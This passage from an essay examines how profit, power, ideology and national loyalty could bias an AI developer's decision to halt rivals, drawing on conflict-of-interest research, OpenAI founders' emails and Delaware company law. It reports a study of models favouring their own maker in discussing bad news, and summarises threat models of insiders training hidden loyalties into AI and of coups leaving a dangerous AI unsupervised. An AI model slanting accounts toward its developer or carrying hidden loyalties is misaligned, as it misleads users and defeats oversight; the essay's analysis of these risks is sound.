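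In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose to be paid for their partner's accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted payment. When they had to disclose their choice, 33% did, and the share of partners who guessed accurately rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary.

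People already know that AI companies would profit if their rivals stopped work, so formally declaring this would add little. If Sah and Loewenstein are right, publishing the size of each executive's stake would help mainly by encouraging executives to reduce it. Disclosure might even make the public feel pressure to agree. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that people trust advice less after learning of an adviser's conflict of interest, but worry that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation.

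Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. When bias is harder to see, expert readers may not respond to disclosure at all. In a trial at a medical journal, telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change their recommendations (Maderer, 2019, *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers*).

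### Drug trials, prescriptions and bond ratings

Medicine has the most evidence from real decisions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies according to who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the finding on whether products worked and low for the finding on overall conclusions.

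The sponsored studies were as good as the others on most standard checks, and better at blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who received which treatment), but their conclusions were less likely to match their own results. The same pattern appears in *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?*, a review of papers that compare several treatments at once. Papers with drug-company funding were more likely to recommend the sponsor's product, although the benefits they measured were not significantly larger. Where the data left room for interpretation, sponsored researchers apparently interpreted them in the sponsor's favour.

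Researchers' financial ties correlate with their opinions as well as their results. In a 1998 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Henry Stelfox and colleagues examined 70 articles from a dispute over the safety of calcium-channel blockers, a class of blood-pressure drugs, and asked the authors about their finances. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to a manufacturer, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. But a manufacturer would prefer to hire someone who already liked its drugs, so these figures don't show that the money changed anyone's mind.

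Even small gifts are associated with different decisions. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) compared industry payments to 279,669 American doctors with the prescriptions they wrote under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal connected with one of four brand-name drugs had higher odds of prescribing that drug over its alternatives. The increase in odds ranged from 18% for a cholesterol drug to more than 100% for an antidepressant. Here too, doctors who already favoured a drug may have been more willing to attend a lunch about it.

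Credit ratings allow a better comparison because the source of the money changed. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did during that period. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or were of lower quality, where one would expect a conflict of interest to matter most. It is hard to explain this pattern as issuers seeking out an agency that already agreed with them.

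Stock analysts had a similar conflict in the 1990s, when their banks were seeking business from the companies the analysts assessed. By the end of the decade, Cain notes, analysts issued about 50 recommendations to buy for every one to sell. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares, though some of them had doubtless believed Enron's false accounts.

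### Studies of technology and AI

Technology companies often control the data that outsiders need to study their products, and they fund much of the research, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. They found that 49% had recent industry ties among their authors, but only 20% of the 295 disclosed any. Such ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work.

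This could mean that companies steer researchers towards users' behaviour and away from the companies' own designs, or that they support people who already study users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether funding changed the findings within a topic.

AI research has equally close links to industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or taken their money. It also criticises a prominent article on AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to businesses, including some that regulation might affect. In medicine, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 38% of 131 studies of commercial AI tools for reading eye scans were independent of the manufacturer.

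These figures show how common conflicts of interest are, but not how they affect anyone's conclusions. Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of industry-funded and independent AI studies of the same question, as Cochrane did for drugs. The few comparisons of opinion show small differences or none. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, and the share was similar in universities and companies. If profit strongly shaped how people in the industry see that danger, the shares might have differed.

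AI models can favour the companies that make them. In a preregistered study, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were easier on their own maker than on the others, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15.

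Finke and Casper could not establish whether developers had caused this deliberately. Either way, it weakens one commenter's hope, expressed in the debate over pivotal acts, that a company's AGI would talk the company out of a bad one. The company's own AI might just repeat the opinion of an executive who consulted it.

### The sceptics' case

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and writer for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in a three-part series for the journal in 2015 that concern about drug-company money had gone beyond the evidence. She wrote that stories of corporate greed are memorable, but few studies show that doctors' ties to industry harm patients. Many treatments exist because doctors and companies worked together. Rules that exclude people with conflicts of interest can also exclude those who know most, and critics of industry have biases of their own, including moral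 outrage.

Suspicion can lead people to discount good evidence. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of made-up drug trials. They trusted a trial less if a company had supposedly funded it, whether the trial was well or badly designed. The coin estimators, by contrast, discounted too little. People could likewise distrust an AI company's warning about a rival even if it were true.

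Three former editors of the same journal replied to Rosenbaum in the *BMJ*, pointing out that judges and journalists are expected to avoid cases and stories in which they have a financial interest. Rosenbaum's demand for proof of harm is reasonable for deciding whether to ban sandwiches from drug companies, but it is harder to meet when a decision happens once and cannot be undone.

The statistical objections are stronger. Companies tend to sponsor trials of drugs they expect to succeed, so their trials could have more favourable results even without bias. To reduce this problem, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled 554 meta-analyses, which pool trials of similar treatments, covering 4,936 trials in all for *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. A preliminary result from about a fifth of the data suggests that commercially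 funded trials exaggerate benefits, but not by much. If independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, comparable commercial trials would find a cut of about 28%.

Publication bias is another problem, because studies that find harm from a conflict of interest may be easier to publish than studies that find none. Some laboratory results have also failed to replicate. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who could take more money from a partner were more inclined to believe that such partners were unfair. A later version of the experiment had enough participants to have a good chance of detecting this effect but did not find it.

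In drug research, though, sponsors cause some of the publication bias. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) checked how 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator had been reported in journals, if at all. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. An interested party can therefore skew the evidence without misjudging any single study, by choosing which studies other people see. AI developers can do this with their own internal tests, though not with a rival's.

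### How far the evidence transfers

An AI company deciding whether to halt its rivals would face a much more ambiguous question than any of these people did. Moore and colleagues chose cases without a clear answer because ambiguity leaves the most room for bias, but even then an auditor can consult the rules and the accounts. Nobody has seen an AI cause human extinction, and the company would know its rivals' systems mainly from the outside. Its staff would also have read about AI risk for years while knowing whose side they were on, much like the bargainers who knew their roles before reading the testimony.

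They would also have no chance to learn from experience, because a company can carry out a permanent halt only once. A rating agency eventually sees whether a bond defaults, and it loses some of its reputation if it is always wrong. In the coin game, even telling people the true values after each of the last three rounds produced no clear improvement, though three rounds may have been too few.

The evidence doesn't show that a gain of $60 billion would distort judgment vastly more than a $9 fee. Doctors' prescriptions varied with meals worth less than $20, and Moore and colleagues could not detect an effect of different pay schemes. Bias may level off once people have taken a side, and a founder who is already a billionaire may care little about further billions. But nobody has run an experiment with life-changing sums.

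The consequences of a mistake might make the company more careful. Its leaders could go to prison or start a war if they attacked a harmless project, and they would die along with everyone else if they left a lethal one alone. Fear of these outcomes should restrain anyone who is knowingly exaggerating, but it would do less to correct an unconscious bias. A $3 bonus for accuracy did not remove that bias from the agents who valued a fictional company, though people who expected to die if they were wrong might look much harder for flaws in their own reasoning.

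Belief in a mission could reduce bias or increase it. People who want to protect humanity may hold themselves to a higher standard, as advisers did in Sah's experiments when they thought clients came first. But they may also see less need to question their motives. If disclosing a conflict of interest can make advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, staff at a company that has given up revenue for safety might feel entitled to the benefit of the doubt. This is a guess, because the experiments on moral licence did not involve groups who shared a belief in a mission.

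If the effect on a halt were about as large as in the auditing study, it would be much smaller than in the earlier example of false alarms. There, an impartial evaluator raised the alarm about 10% of harmless projects and the company about 40%. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts about 1.4 times as often as the others did. Applying that ratio would give the company a false-alarm rate of 14%. If it still raised the alarm about 95% of lethal projects, the chance that its alarm was correct would be

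(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.14) ≈ 43%,

compared with 21% for the company in the original example and 50% for the impartial evaluator, which raised the alarm about 90% of lethal projects. A gap that small between the company and the evaluator would still justify a second opinion, but it would be a poor reason to ignore the company. The true effect could be larger or smaller, since nothing guarantees that auditors' approvals and warnings of extinction respond to money in the same way.

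The bargaining experiments suggest some ways to reduce the bias. A company could be required to write down the best case that a rival's project is safe before trying to halt it. Outside evaluators could judge test results from several companies' models without knowing which company made each one, although a skilled evaluator might recognise a model from its answers. Both methods would address how people interpret the evidence, which Babcock and Loewenstein identified as the source of much of the bias.

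No experiment has tested whether people become impartial when they give up a stake they have held for years. The agents on a fixed fee give some reason to doubt that they would. Their pay did not depend on their client's success, and they had met the client only that day, yet their private valuations were still biased in the client's favor.

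## Power, ideology, prestige and national loyalty

People can be partial even when they have no money at stake. The leaders of an AI developer might also want power or fame, hold strong beliefs about AI, or feel loyal to their country. If these motives can distort a decision to halt rivals as badly as profit can, it is not obvious why critics should single out profit.

### The dispute in medicine

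In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, rejected a claim against Imperial Tobacco over a lifelong smoker's illness. He thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the other side's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that this kind of reasoning confuses two things. Everybody has interests, including opinions, training and ambitions, but only some of them are conflicts of interest. They offer three rules of thumb for telling which:

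- The person could in principle get rid of it. A researcher can sell shares but can't shed an education.
- It biases judgment in a consistent direction. Sponsorship favours the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question.
- Its influence can reach far beyond one person, as when an industry pays for much of the research in a field.

Bero and Grundy accept that some conflicts of interest are not financial. For example, we can usually expect people to help their friends and harm their enemies, and people can often rearrange their duties to avoid judging either.

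They also warn that rules against opinions can backfire. They cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees, which sometimes excluded experts for "intellectual conflicts of interest". Every such exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and no committee excluded anyone for supporting a product.

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that financial and non-financial conflicts of interest do not differ in any important way. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated to satisfy scientific curiosity. Religious beliefs about embryos held back stem cell research in several countries, arguably more than any single company could have. Wiersma and colleagues agree that people can't put their beliefs aside, but think people can declare them.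 A committee that decides whether to subsidise a drug could ask whether any member has the disease the drug treats, then discuss the answer or limit that member's vote.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for doctors, already asks for something similar. Its code, quoted in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, counts a clear, publicly stated opinion on the matter under review as a "personal non-pecuniary interest" if others could reasonably see it as prejudicial. Yudkowsky, Critch and Amodei would have an interest to declare under that standard before they discussed a halt, as would most people who have thought hard about one.

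Dennis Thompson, whose definition of a conflict of interest the National Academies built on, takes a position between the two camps. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), he accepts that ambition and friendship can cause conflicts too. He writes that rules usually target money because it is "more objective, fungible, and quantifiable", not because it corrupts people more. For AI developers, it then matters both how strong their other interests are and whether any rule could deal with them.

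### Who would control AGI

OpenAI's founders tried early on to keep money out of their decisions. In June 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, sent a plan for the lab to Elon Musk, who co-founded it and later started a rival, xAI. Staff would receive shares through Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict. He, Musk, Bill Gates and two other billionaires would govern the lab, and the five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The exchange is in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of emails released in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

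The founders never set up that five-person board, but the plan shows that people can remove much of the profit interest from a project and still leave a handful of men to decide for everyone.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they needed billions of dollars and were negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control and the post of chief executive. That September two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them that he didn't want such control, and that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever and Brockman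 thought it unwise to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk ended the talks within minutes and left OpenAI's board the following February.

Money and power were hard to separate in this quarrel. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from challenging Musk over control, because they thought their equity was good enough. Musk, by OpenAI's account, said he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. A project of that size would give even a billionaire founder a use for more money.

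OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, and some of Musk's messages are more moderate. He wrote that his initial control would "change quickly", that he wanted about a quarter of the influence on a board of perhaps sixteen, and that if everyone else on it opposed him and his allies, "we should probably lose". In May 2026, Altman told the jury that Musk had refused to sign a contract making his control temporary, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman also testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested passing it to his children. Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from years earlier, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he and OpenAI won the case. The 2017 emails are better evidence because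 the people who wrote them still hoped to work with Musk.

PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* covers a blog post that Altman wrote a month before testifying, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house. In it, he said that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". The ring in Tolkien's novels corrupts even those who mean to use it well. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, quotes Altman's proposal to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This also suits OpenAI's business, since the company sells access to its technology. But sharing the technology would rule out a pivotal act, because a company that could stop all other AI work would have the ring.

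### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) explains why an interest in power could do more damage than an interest in money. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government has always needed many other people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. AI that can do their work would remove this check. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside a developer could train hidden loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else.

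A halt that stopped only rivals would make the third route easier, because no competitor would have comparable AI to resist the company's leaders. Those leaders would not need to own any shares. At Anthropic, the founders hold a special voting share that carries no profits, so giving away all their equity would not by itself reduce their control.

Lost money is also easier to restore than lost power. If the company in the earlier example gained $3 trillion from a halt, a government could tax the gain or break up the company. The government could do neither if the company's leaders had taken it over.

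A reader of the report adds that an attempted coup would help a dangerous AI to take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and would have few people to supervise it. A founder who halted rivals out of ambition could therefore cause the disaster that the halt was supposed to prevent. Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. But it requires only one or two well-placed people who want to seize power, and nobody could identify them from a company's accounts.

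### Beliefs about AI

Some of the strongest disagreements about AI have little to do with money. The *New York Times* described an argument at a party between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected that people would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk has since said that Page's attitude is the reason OpenAI exists. Someone with Page's outlook might reject a halt to AI development even if humanity needed one, and someone already convinced that AI will kill everyone might order a halt on thin evidence.

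People may firmly believe AI is dangerous because they have studied it, so having a firm belief isn't the same as being biased. A belief becomes more like a conflict of interest when the person who holds it would lose something by changing it. *Beyond Money*, an article about doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, suggests that moral convictions may be a stronger source of conflict than money. People want to preserve their integrity and keep the respect of others who share their views.

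Employees of an AI developer could lose both by deciding that a rival's project was safe, particularly if they joined because they thought such projects were deadly. Critch expects that a company planning a pivotal act would hire only people who accepted the plan. If so, consulting more of its staff would not help much.

### The wish to be first

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he described the new lab's mission as creating "the first general AI". In November Brockman hoped to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But in July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

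All of this is consistent with a sincere wish for safety, since a lab that falls behind has little influence. One reader of the emails suggested a way to tell whether that wish is the real motive. People who want to do the most important thing themselves will find reasons why nobody else can be trusted with it, and will rarely consider joining another project to improve it. The founding of OpenAI fits this pattern, but it would also make sense if DeepMind really had been untrustworthy.

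A desire for prestige might lead a developer's leaders to support or oppose a halt. They could want to be remembered for saving the world, or for building the first AGI, which they couldn't do if the halt applied to them too. When Brockman wrote in 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he recognized the danger of caring too much about the race.

### Loyalty to one country

OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post that it is "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", and in the next sentence that its mission is to benefit all of humanity, about 4% of which lives in the United States. National rivalry was already a concern in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI that ended in a "government project",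 but gave no date.

A person can impartially believe that democracies should lead in AI because their voters and courts can hold powerful people to account. Someone in a country with no AI industry might well agree. But that argument applies equally to France or Japan, so a developer that wants the United States to keep the lead has to explain why it should matter which democracy is ahead.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that such loyalty has limits. In February 2026 the company refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI. It had wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). Desmarais reports that the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop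 using Claude, while OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic put a principle ahead of its government's wishes and some of its revenue. But its condition on surveillance protected only Americans, and an agent for all humanity would also have to care about everyone else's privacy. A federal appeals court upheld the label that September, partly because it accepted that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. A government that reasons this way may not let a company decide on humanity's behalf, whatever the company's loyalties.

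### Is profit special?

Applying Bero and Grundy's first two tests, and Thompson's point about measurement, to all five interests gives roughly this result:

| Interest | Can its holder give it up? | Can outsiders measure it? | Which way does it push? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Yes, by selling or donating shares | Yes, in dollars | Towards whatever raises the company's value |
| Power | Partly, by giving up votes or office | Votes can be counted, but ambition can't | Towards whatever leaves its holder in charge |
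| Ideology | No | No | Depends on the belief |
| Prestige | No | No | Either way |
| National loyalty | Rarely | No | Usually towards stopping foreign projects |

Judges must step aside if they own shares in a party, but not merely because they hold opinions about the law. Courts don't accept the argument here that everyone is partial, so if profit alone disqualified people, ideology and patriotism would have to as well, leaving nobody to decide. The difference is justified because a panel can balance people who fear AI with people who don't, as Bero and Grundy recommend, but nobody can balance a panel of one company's shareholders. For the same reason, a panel of Americans would need some foreign members before it could fairly judge a halt to Chinese AI.

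The other conclusion is that removing profit is necessary but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient. In the earlier example of a harmful act, a private gain of 10 raised the chance that a lone actor would go ahead from 16% to 50%. If half of that gain were money and half were the pleasure of being in charge, taking away the money would lower the chance only to 31%.

"Necessary" is harder to defend, because a profit interest sometimes restrains people. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding "interests"*, describe how seventeenth-century writers hoped that rational self-interest would tame destructive passions. A founder with a fortune in the company would hesitate to ruin it by burning all GPUs, as a zealot with no shares might. This is a reason to worry about zealots, but it doesn't help a developer whose halt would spare its own business. Profit and ambition usually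 both favor such a halt, so removing the profit should help.

A separate rule for profit is also practical. Anyone can estimate what a founder's shares would gain from a halt and check later whether the founder has sold them. Once outsiders know who would have to stop, they know which decision would benefit the founder financially. A rule about shares therefore avoids the inquiry into motives that Thompson considers intrusive. A rule against strong opinions would require such an inquiry and would be easy to abuse. If a government barred everyone who had warned about extinction from a panel on halting AI, the remaining members would probably suit the industry, as they did at the Food and Drug Administration.

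Of the other interests in the table, power is the only one a similar rule could cover, because votes and offices are recorded and people can give them up. Before any halt, a developer's leaders could sign a binding agreement to hand control to someone else once the halt began. According to Altman, Musk would not put his own promise to give up control into a contract.

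## What company law lets directors do for humanity

Company directors owe a duty of loyalty much like a trustee's, but they owe it to the company and its shareholders. Judges developed the duty to stop directors from enriching themselves at the shareholders' expense, so a decision that makes every shareholder richer arouses little suspicion, even if it harms outsiders. Directors are more likely to be sued for giving up profit to help the public.

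An AI developer's board might want to halt its rivals or stop its own work, and the law treats these decisions very differently. Delaware's rules matter most because Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American businesses, are Delaware companies.

### Shareholder primacy

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' benefit. Its most famous case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford's company had stopped paying special dividends, although it had a surplus of about $112 million. Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued. Michigan's highest court held that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let the company build a huge new plant, because "judges are not business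 experts".

Ford claimed to put the public before profit, but he may also have had a commercial reason to withhold dividends. The Dodges were using their Ford dividends to help fund a rival car, so withholding them deprived a competitor of money.

The duty to shareholders is strictest when directors sell the company. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the board of Revlon, a cosmetics company, had favoured one bidder partly to protect the company's lenders. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once a sale was inevitable, the directors had to get shareholders the best price. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis, Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was too high for Twitter's directors to refuse, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.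 This slightly overstates the duty, since Delaware boards may sometimes refuse every bid and stay independent. But if an ordinary AI company's board had decided to sell for cash, it could not choose a careful buyer over a reckless one who offered more.

*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, a website that published most classified advertisements free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, controlled the company, while eBay owned about 28%. When eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a plan that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public service. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company cases, struck down the plan because it could not accept a policy that "admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of a for-profit company. Nobody had asked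 the court to make craigslist charge for its advertisements, and the site went on publishing most of them free.

### The business judgment rule

In practice, directors have far more freedom than these cases suggest. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors made a decision on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it would help the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, judges won't ask whether the decision was wise.

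In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team complained that the team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Wrigley allegedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case and offered its own business reason for protecting the neighbourhood, which was that its decline might keep fans away or reduce the stadium's value.

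The presumption fails if most directors have a conflict of interest. They may then have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company and its shareholders. A court applying this test would not ask whether a halt to AI development was fair to anyone else.

### Public benefit corporations

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding document. Anthropic's named benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*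 (2026).

In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, the Court of Chancery said that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026), whereas directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance stockholder wealth against other people's interests.

The same section makes the duty to balance hard to enforce. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To overturn an informed, disinterested decision, a shareholder must therefore show that no sensible person would have approved it. Unless the directors have a conflict of interest or the company's founding document provides otherwise, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith. This can protect directors from paying damages,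 because Delaware companies can excuse them from liability for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Section 365 gives members of the public no claim on the directors, even if the company's conduct harms them. Under section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

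Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. At the first day's closing price, $2 million would have bought about 20,600 shares, or roughly 0.0001% of the company, so a philanthropist worried about AI could buy enough shares to have the right to sue. For most such lawsuits, they would have to buy the shares before the decision they wanted to challenge, and the lenient test in section 365 would still apply. OpenAI is still private, and a 2% stake would cost $25 billion at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum in which OpenAI also made commitments to California's attorney general.

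### Halting rivals at a profit

Suppose the directors of an ordinary company sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and find a lawful way to end their rivals' AI work, perhaps by buying the rivals and closing their laboratories with regulators' approval. As in the earlier example, the company's value rises from $1 trillion to $4 trillion, and a founder on the board who owns 2% gains $60 billion.

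Delaware law would not normally treat that $60 billion as a conflict of interest. A director has a conflict if they stand to receive something other shareholders won't, such as a payment from the other side of a deal. Here every share quadruples in value, so the founder's interest matches the other shareholders'. In *Dimes*, shares worth a few thousand pounds were enough to disqualify the Lord Chancellor. Company law usually treats a director's shares as an advantage, because they give the director a reason to look after the other owners.

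The business judgment rule would therefore protect the decision, and few shareholders would want to challenge it. The shareholders most likely to object are those who also own shares in rival companies. A fund that owned 1% of every AI company would gain $30 billion on this developer, but it might lose much of that on the others.

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) suggests that such a fund would have no case. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that the directors had pursued the company's profits at the expense of the wider economy. Like most investors, he owned shares in many companies, so harm to the economy could cost him more than Meta earned for him. The Court of Chancery dismissed his claim, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of everything else in their portfolios.

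The founder would have a recognised conflict if they also owned, say, a data-centre business that would buy the rivals' equipment cheaply. In March 2025, Delaware made it easier to protect such a deal from legal challenge. If informed, disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith, or disinterested shareholders vote for it, courts generally can't cancel it or award damages because of the conflict. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal they aren't a party to, unless a challenger has strong and specific evidence otherwise. A controlling shareholder who wants to buy out all the others needs both kinds of approval to get this protection.

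Shareholders argued that the changes were unconstitutional because they took away the Court of Chancery's traditional powers and wrongly applied to past deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026). The independent directors and shareholders who can now approve a conflicted deal protect the company's owners, and they don't have to consider whether the founder can be trusted to decide for humanity.

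The result is much the same for a PBC. Under the Delaware Code, owning its shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing the three interests, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. The directors would have to consider their rivals' staff and the customers facing higher prices. But they could conclude that survival mattered more, and neither group could sue them under the statute.

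Directors who knowingly make their company break the law, however, violate their duty of loyalty, even if the crime is profitable. The Court of Chancery wrote in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case about the same coal company as *Caperton*, that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." This rule would apply to stopping a rival by burning its chips. But a director who owned no shares would be just as liable as the founder, so the rule doesn't address self-interest.

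### Stopping the company's own work

Suppose the directors come to believe that their company's next model could kill everyone, and want to stop developing it. Company law less clearly permits this decision, even though the directors would be acting against their own financial interests.

Taken literally, an exclusive focus on shareholders' wealth leads to absurd results. An ordinary company might be worth $1.5 trillion if it continued its work safely, nothing if the work caused extinction, and $74 billion if it stopped building new models and lived off its present ones. The $1.5 trillion is roughly Anthropic's value at its offering, and the $74 billion is roughly the earlier estimate of what its existing profits would be worth if they lasted forever. If the chance of extinction is *p*, continuing is worth (1 − *p*) × $1.5 trillion on average, which is more than $74 billion unless *p* is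 above 95%.

By this calculation, directors should continue even if they think there is a 90% chance that everyone will die. Shareholders would prefer to live, but *McRitchie* concerns what directors owe them as investors in one company, and the same reasoning might leave out their interest in staying alive.

A judge is very unlikely to enforce that calculation. The directors could say that a dangerous model would bring lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke regulators, and the business judgment rule would probably protect them. A court would be even less likely to order them to build the model. They would run a greater risk if they announced that stopping would cost shareholders nearly everything and that they were doing it for humanity anyway. They would then be in a similar position to Newmark and Buckmaster, who lost partly because they openly stated their aims. An ordinary company's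 directors are safer if they can give a business reason, even when it isn't their main one.

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can give their real reason for halting AI work. If they had looked at the evidence and weighed the shareholders' losses, they would only need to show that some person of sound judgment could approve the decision. A decision to halt because of a serious risk of extinction should easily meet that test. The directors could probably justify a long pause, or even a permanent end to the work, although they could not ignore the shareholders.

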